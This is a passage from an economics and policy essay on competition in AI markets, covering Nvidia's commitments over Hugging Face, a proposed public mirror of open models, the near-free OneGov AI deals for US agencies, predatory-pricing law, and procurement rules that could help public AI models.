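
Nvidia has made such promises before. When it tried to buy Arm, whose designs are in nearly all mobile phones, it offered to keep licensing them to everybody. Britain's competition authority concluded in 2021 that the offer would not solve the problem, the American government sued to block the deal, and Nvidia gave up in February 2022. In 2020, China approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox on condition that Nvidia treat Chinese customers fairly. In September 2025, the Chinese regulator said that a preliminary investigation had found a breach, but this is poor evidence about Nvidia's honesty because China and the United States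 were in a trade dispute and American export controls had stopped Nvidia from selling China its best chips.

If the authorities accept promises in the Hugging Face case, specific commitments will matter more than a general promise to stay open. Nvidia should commit to hosting public and non-commercial models for free for ten years rather than five. A monitor could publish how the site ranks models and how long it takes to support each kind of chip after a new model appears. Universities and small developers would need the right to complain directly and get a decision within weeks. Nvidia's chip salespeople should not see data on which hardware the site's users choose. These terms would not burden Nvidia much if it intends to do what Huang wrote.

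### A public copy of the models

Delangue responds to the worry about Nvidia by saying that anyone unhappy can copy Hugging Face's open-source software and carry on. This is true of the Transformers library, but the program that runs the website is not open, and a copy of the library would still need somewhere to fetch models from.

Governments could provide that place by keeping their own copy, or mirror, of the most useful open models. Universities have mirrored the free operating system Linux for decades. Storing ten thousand models averaging 100 gigabytes each, or one million gigabytes in total, would cost about $240,000 a year at a cloud price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month. Delivering the files to users would cost more, though Europe's publicly funded research networks could carry much of the traffic. The mirror would have to leave out models whose licences forbid copying, and publish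 a digital fingerprint of each file so users could check that nobody had altered it.

A mirror would protect public models against charges, removal and sudden changes of terms. It wouldn't help with ranking, because few people would browse a government archive for new models, and it wouldn't help AMD's customers. Its main value might be as a threat, like the generating plant that the Rural Electrification Administration proposed for Meadville. Hugging Face would have less to gain from charging public developers if they could move in an afternoon. For this to work, the mirror has to be running before anyone needs it, and the Transformers library has to keep letting users change the default address. An authority could make the library requirement a condition of approving the deal.

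## Near-free AI for governments and schools

A public model needs first customers, most likely ministries, schools and universities. In August 2025, the leading AI companies began offering their assistants to American federal agencies for a dollar or less, a price no public provider could match without a subsidy.

### The dollar deals and what replaced them

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the federal government, arranged the offers under a programme called OneGov. OpenAI was first, offering a year of ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency and, as MeriTalk reported, 60 days' unlimited use of its advanced models. The price under GSA's earlier contract was $191 a year per user, according to Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. Anthropic matched the $1 price within a week, and Google and xAI undercut it. Microsoft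 offered its Copilot assistant free for up to 12 months to agencies that already had its G5 office licences (Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft to Offer US Over $6b in Savings on Cloud Services* (2025)).

The current prices come from GSA's *Buy SI*, a price list updated on 25 November 2026. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI.)

| Company | Original price | Price in late November 2026 |
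|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency | 50% off tokens until December 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1 per agency | 40% off tokens until January 2029 |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | Unchanged until February 2027 |
| xAI | $0.42 per agency | Unchanged until March 2027 |
| Perplexity | $0.25 per agency | Unchanged until March 2027 |

By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders, giving about 3.4 million people access, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending, but behavioral dependency might lock in federal workers*. Many of those people may never have used the tools. GSA says the AI agreements had saved $1.4 billion by September, or about $400 for each employee with access. That is more than twice the old price of ChatGPT, so the figure probably includes several products at list price. Few agencies would have paid that much for every employee, so the real saving must be smaller.

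OpenAI's new agreement runs for 27 months from October 2026. It has no minimum purchase, and states, cities and tribal governments can use it too. The blog Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI must also give GSA data on usage and savings. Anthropic switched to charging by use a few weeks later. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, points out that agencies' bills are now hard to predict because a few heavy users can account for much of the cost. Google has extended its 47-cent price twice, most recently to 28 February 2027 (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*).

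### Students and whole countries

AI companies have made similar offers to students and teachers. In the spring of 2025 OpenAI gave American and Canadian college students two months of its paid ChatGPT plan, and Google offered American students its own paid plan free until the end of the 2026 exams. OpenAI later made a version of ChatGPT free for American schoolteachers until June 2027. California State University paid about $17 million to give 460,000 students and 63,000 staff ChatGPT for 18 months, or about $22 a person per year.

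In November 2025, OpenAI began giving anyone in India who signed up a free year of its cheaper paid plan. Google offered customers of the Indian phone company Jio its paid plan free for 18 months.

Under agreements with AI companies, Estonia began giving its upper secondary students ChatGPT in September 2025, and Iceland ran a trial of Anthropic's Claude with teachers. OpenAI's programme for countries also covers data centres, starting with one in the United Arab Emirates. A government that signs such an agreement may see less need for its own model, but the Emirates have kept funding theirs, including the Falcon series.

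### What it costs to serve a civil servant

OpenAI used about 870 H100 equivalents per million users in 2025. At $2.50 per chip-hour, computing costs about $19 per user per year, so a dollar pays for about 19 days of one person's average use. If an agency has 10,000 employees and a third of them use the assistant as much as the average ChatGPT user, serving them would cost about $63,000 a year. Even if the true cost were a tenth of this, the agency would be paying a tiny fraction of it.

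The companies can easily afford the loss. If all 3.5 million federal employees with access used an assistant five times as much as the average user, the cost would be about $330 million a year, shared among several companies. That is less than 1 percent of what OpenAI alone planned to spend on compute in 2026.

The later prices appear to cover the cost of running the models. In late 2025, OpenAI reportedly spent about 30 percent of its revenue from paying customers on running its models for them. If government work costs the same, half-price tokens still cover the running costs, though they contribute less towards training. California State's $22 a person would also cover the estimated $19 cost, even if everybody on campus used the service. The dollar deals and the free student plans are therefore the offers priced below cost.

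### The American and European tests

American law does not forbid selling at a loss. In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993), the Supreme Court held that a predatory pricing claim requires proof that the price was below an appropriate measure of cost and that the seller was likely to recoup its losses. The Court did not choose the measure, but many courts use average variable cost, which Phillip Areeda and Donald Turner proposed in 1975. For an AI assistant, this would include the chips and power used to answer questions but not the cost of training the model.

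The dollar deals clearly fail the cost test, but recoupment would be much harder to prove. A company would have to raise its prices above the competitive level and keep them there long enough to recover the loss. So far the federal government has moved from nearly free access to large discounts, and it can choose among five suppliers. In *Who Wins AI?*, Gahntz (2026) describes four possible futures for the AI market and expects leading developers to earn oligopoly profits only in the one where models stay distinct and expensive to build. If models become interchangeable, no company will recoup its losses.

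Proving that a price is below cost can also be hard. In the 1990s, American Airlines cut fares and added flights on routes from Dallas when low-cost airlines entered, then raised fares after those airlines left. The government sued and lost on appeal in 2003 because the court rejected all its measures of cost.

European law can prohibit a wider range of prices but applies only to dominant companies. Under the *AKZO* judgment of 1991, courts presume that a dominant company abuses its position if it charges less than average variable cost. A price above that but below average total cost is illegal if it is part of a plan to eliminate a competitor. Regulators do not have to prove that the company could later recoup its losses. In 2019 the European Commission fined Qualcomm €242 million for selling modem chips below cost to Huawei and ZTE, two customers that a small British rival, Icera, needed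 to grow. The General Court upheld most of the decision in 2024. Courts could apply the same reasoning to an offer aimed at the first few ministries that a public model might serve.

The first step would be to show that an AI company was dominant, but market share, the usual evidence, is unreliable here. Thomas (2026), in *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models*, examines revenue, tokens processed, downloads and web traffic, and finds that no available data cover the whole market in comparable units. For example, 120 OneGov orders at a dollar or less each bring in at most $120 of revenue, yet they gave millions of people access. Web traffic leaves out assistants built into other software, and downloads leave out closed models. Token counts give more weight to AI agents, which may process thousands of times as much text as a person asking questions. Thomas therefore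 suggests looking directly at the effects on competition instead of calculating shares first.

Ask Sage, a small American company, protested that OpenAI's price would lock agencies in. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which hears disputes over federal contracts, dismissed the protest in December 2025 without ruling on whether the price was fair (GAO's *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025)). GSA had changed an existing contract with a reseller, a kind of change GAO does not review, and Ask Sage was only one of that reseller's suppliers.

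### Why a reputation for price wars works

An incumbent might accept a loss in one market to deter rivals in others. The economist Reinhard Selten showed in 1978 why this strategy can fail. Suppose a chain has shops in ten towns, and a different potential rival in each town decides in turn whether to enter. A price war costs the chain more than sharing the town. In the last town, the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it shares. The ninth rival can foresee this and expects no price war either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town.

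David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, resolved this paradox in 1982 by assuming that rivals are slightly unsure what kind of chain they face. A few chains might prefer to fight, perhaps because their costs are very low. An ordinary chain then has a reason to start price wars in the early towns, because sharing a market even once would reveal that it is ordinary and encourage other rivals to enter.

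In Kreps and Wilson's version, suppose a rival gains as much from peaceful entry as it loses in a price war, and the chain gains more from having a town to itself than a price war costs it. With ten towns left, the next rival stays out if it sees more than a 1 in 1,024 chance that the chain prefers to fight. The threshold doubles with each town. If rivals put that chance at 1 percent, the first four stay out without the chain cutting a price.

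A reputation for cutting prices against new entrants could work well for AI companies, which sell in many countries while public providers appear one at a time. But a company earns that reputation by cutting prices when a competitor enters, and no leading developer is known to have done so in response to a public model. A public sponsor may also be harder to deter than a private competitor. If incumbents respond to a government-funded model by cutting their prices sharply, the country's citizens benefit, and the government may count the project as a success.

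### How the airlines reacted to Southwest

The best evidence of how incumbents respond to a rival that has not yet entered their market comes from American aviation. When the low-cost airline Southwest served the airports at both ends of a route, it became much more likely to start flying the route itself. In a 2008 paper, Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson tracked other airlines' fares on those routes, using the ticket data described in Chicago Booth's *The Threat of Southwest Airlines*. More than half of the total fall in the incumbents' fares came before Southwest flew the route. The incumbents did not make similar cuts on routes from nearby airports that Southwest did not serve.

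The study found mixed evidence on whether the airlines wanted to keep Southwest out or were preparing for its arrival. Cheap tickets might win loyal customers, which helps in either case. *Network Effects and Incumbent Response to Entry Threats* (2025) repeated the analysis with data from 1999 to 2022 and found smaller price cuts before entry, of 6 to 8 percent, followed by cuts of 16 to 18 percent after entry. Incumbents also added capacity up to six quarters before the threat existed. They may have anticipated Southwest's arrival, or Southwest may have chosen routes that were already growing. The second possibility would also complicate any study of AI companies.

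| Airline study | Equivalent for AI |
|---|---|
| A route | The government or school market in one country |
| Southwest serves both airports but not the route | The legislature has paid for a public model's development, but no service is open |
| Southwest starts flying the route | The public service opens |
| Average fare in each quarter | Price per active user, counting free months and credits |
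| Routes Southwest does not threaten | The same company's offers in similar countries without a public project |

Companies keep many of their contracts confidential, so this study would depend on public buyers publishing what they pay and how many people use the service. It would also need to cover several countries, and few have come close to launching a public assistant.

The existing offers show little sign of being a response to public rivals. The American offers came within two months of each other, in a country that was not building a public assistant. The Indian offers look more suspicious, because the government was paying for several domestic models at the time, including those of BharatGen, a consortium led by a public university. But India is also one of the largest markets for AI assistants, and Google was offering students free plans in Indonesia, Japan and Brazil at about the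 same time, so it had not singled out India.

### The ordinary reasons for giving AI away

Companies often give away a first year to win customers. GSA sought the offers because, it says, agencies wanted to try the tools before starting a lengthy purchase. The prices also look designed for headlines, since a 53-cent difference wouldn't lead an agency to choose Gemini over ChatGPT.

Rivalry among the companies explains even more. Microsoft gave federal agencies free security upgrades after 2021, and its salespeople told ProPublica that they expected the offer to take cloud business from Amazon. When the trial ended, the Defense Department and many civilian agencies began paying. One former salesperson said the offer got the government "hooked on Azure", Microsoft's cloud service. This is evidence that free offers can lock in public buyers, but Microsoft was competing with another very large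 company.

Learning from users is a weaker explanation in government, because contracts usually restrict what a company can do with agencies' data. It is more plausible for students on consumer plans. Students also tend to keep using at work the tools they learned to use at university.

These explanations are enough to account for the offers. Charging by use after a free year could be part of an ordinary promotion or a plan to exploit captive customers. It would be a clearer warning sign if governments paid more than private companies of the same size, but they currently pay less.

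### What a free year takes from a public provider

A near-free offer can hurt a public provider even if the company doesn't intend it to. It takes away the provider's first customers, who would have helped improve the service by correcting its mistakes and persuaded other ministries to try it. It also makes the provider's budget request look unnecessary, as Free File did for the Internal Revenue Service's own filing service.

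Suppose a government with 300,000 employees could run an adequate public assistant for $20 million a year. A finance ministry that looks only at the first year would compare this with a commercial offer of $1. Over five years, the public assistant would cost $100 million. The commercial service might cost almost nothing in the first year and then half the old annual price of $191 per employee, for a total of about $115 million. The first-year offer would therefore mislead only a government that doesn't consider the later years. If the public assistant were much worse, the $15 million saving would not justify choosing it.

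The American government has experienced this on a small scale. GSA runs its own platform, USAi, through which agencies can use several companies' models. The platform was free until September 2026, when GSA began charging for it (Will's *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (2026)). Agencies now pay a platform fee plus usage costs, while a year of Gemini cost 47 cents. USAi still lets agencies switch between companies' models without changing platforms, which a single company's offer does not.

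That mattered in February 2026, when President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The health department disabled Claude, and NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude* quoted an employee at the department's drug regulator who said the decision would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts". The $1 offer was then about six months old, so the work must have begun well before it, and the low price did not create all of the dependence. The department also had ChatGPT to fall back on. A court paused the order in March, and GSA restored Anthropic's access.

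### Rules for buying

Federal purchasing rules already warn officials about "buying-in", which means bidding below cost and hoping to recover the loss through later contracts. Agencies can protect themselves by agreeing on the later price before accepting the low one, but most of the 2025 deals did not publicly set a later price. FedScoop found that Google's reseller said only that customers would have to renew at a price per user, and that Anthropic's reseller gave no renewal terms. Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law, said in a university webinar that most people stay with a tool "because it's just such a pain to migrate". The 2026 agreements protect agencies more because they fix a percentage discount for more than two years, but that doesn't stop a company from raising the list price.

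Governments can also limit the length of supply contracts and the share of a customer's needs that one supplier covers. In 2006 Germany's competition authority barred the gas company E.ON Ruhrgas from signing contracts longer than two years with local distributors if it supplied over 80 percent of their needs. New suppliers won business, and the authority let the limits lapse in 2010 because competition had improved. A similar rule for AI would let a ministry accept a free year of service but require it to hold an open competition afterwards.

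The right to take data elsewhere has achieved less by itself. The largest cloud companies dropped their fees for departing customers in 2024, before the EU's Data Act could force them to, but Britain's competition authority found in 2025 that fewer than 1 percent of cloud customers changed provider each year. To switch AI assistants, an agency would need to export its instructions, saved projects and records of past answers in a form another model could use. GSA's proposed contract terms would help because, according to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026), they give the government ownership of data connected with the AI.

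Open standards work if the buyer persists. Munich moved about 15,000 computers to Linux over a decade, then voted in 2017 to return to Windows. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein has gone further with free office software and expected to save about €15 million in licence fees in 2026, compared with a one-off investment of €9 million. A ministry whose software can call any company's model will find it easier to try a public one.

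The most direct remedy is to reserve some demand for public models. EU law already lets public bodies buy from an organisation they control without holding a tender. But in a 2013 study of American timber auctions, Susan Athey and colleagues concluded that sales open only to small firms reduced both efficiency and revenue, and that giving small bidders a price advantage in open auctions would have helped them at little cost. For AI, this suggests giving public models a modest preference in tasks they perform well, such as translation between national languages, rather than ordering every ministry to use them.

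Buying rules can also exclude public models by accident. Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026) reports that Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir objected to terms that might exclude open-source AI from federal contracts. A clause that did so would bar Apertus at any price. GSA also expects cloud services to have, or be seeking, a federal security authorisation, which is expensive for a small organisation. A government that wanted to buy public models could pay for that security review itself.
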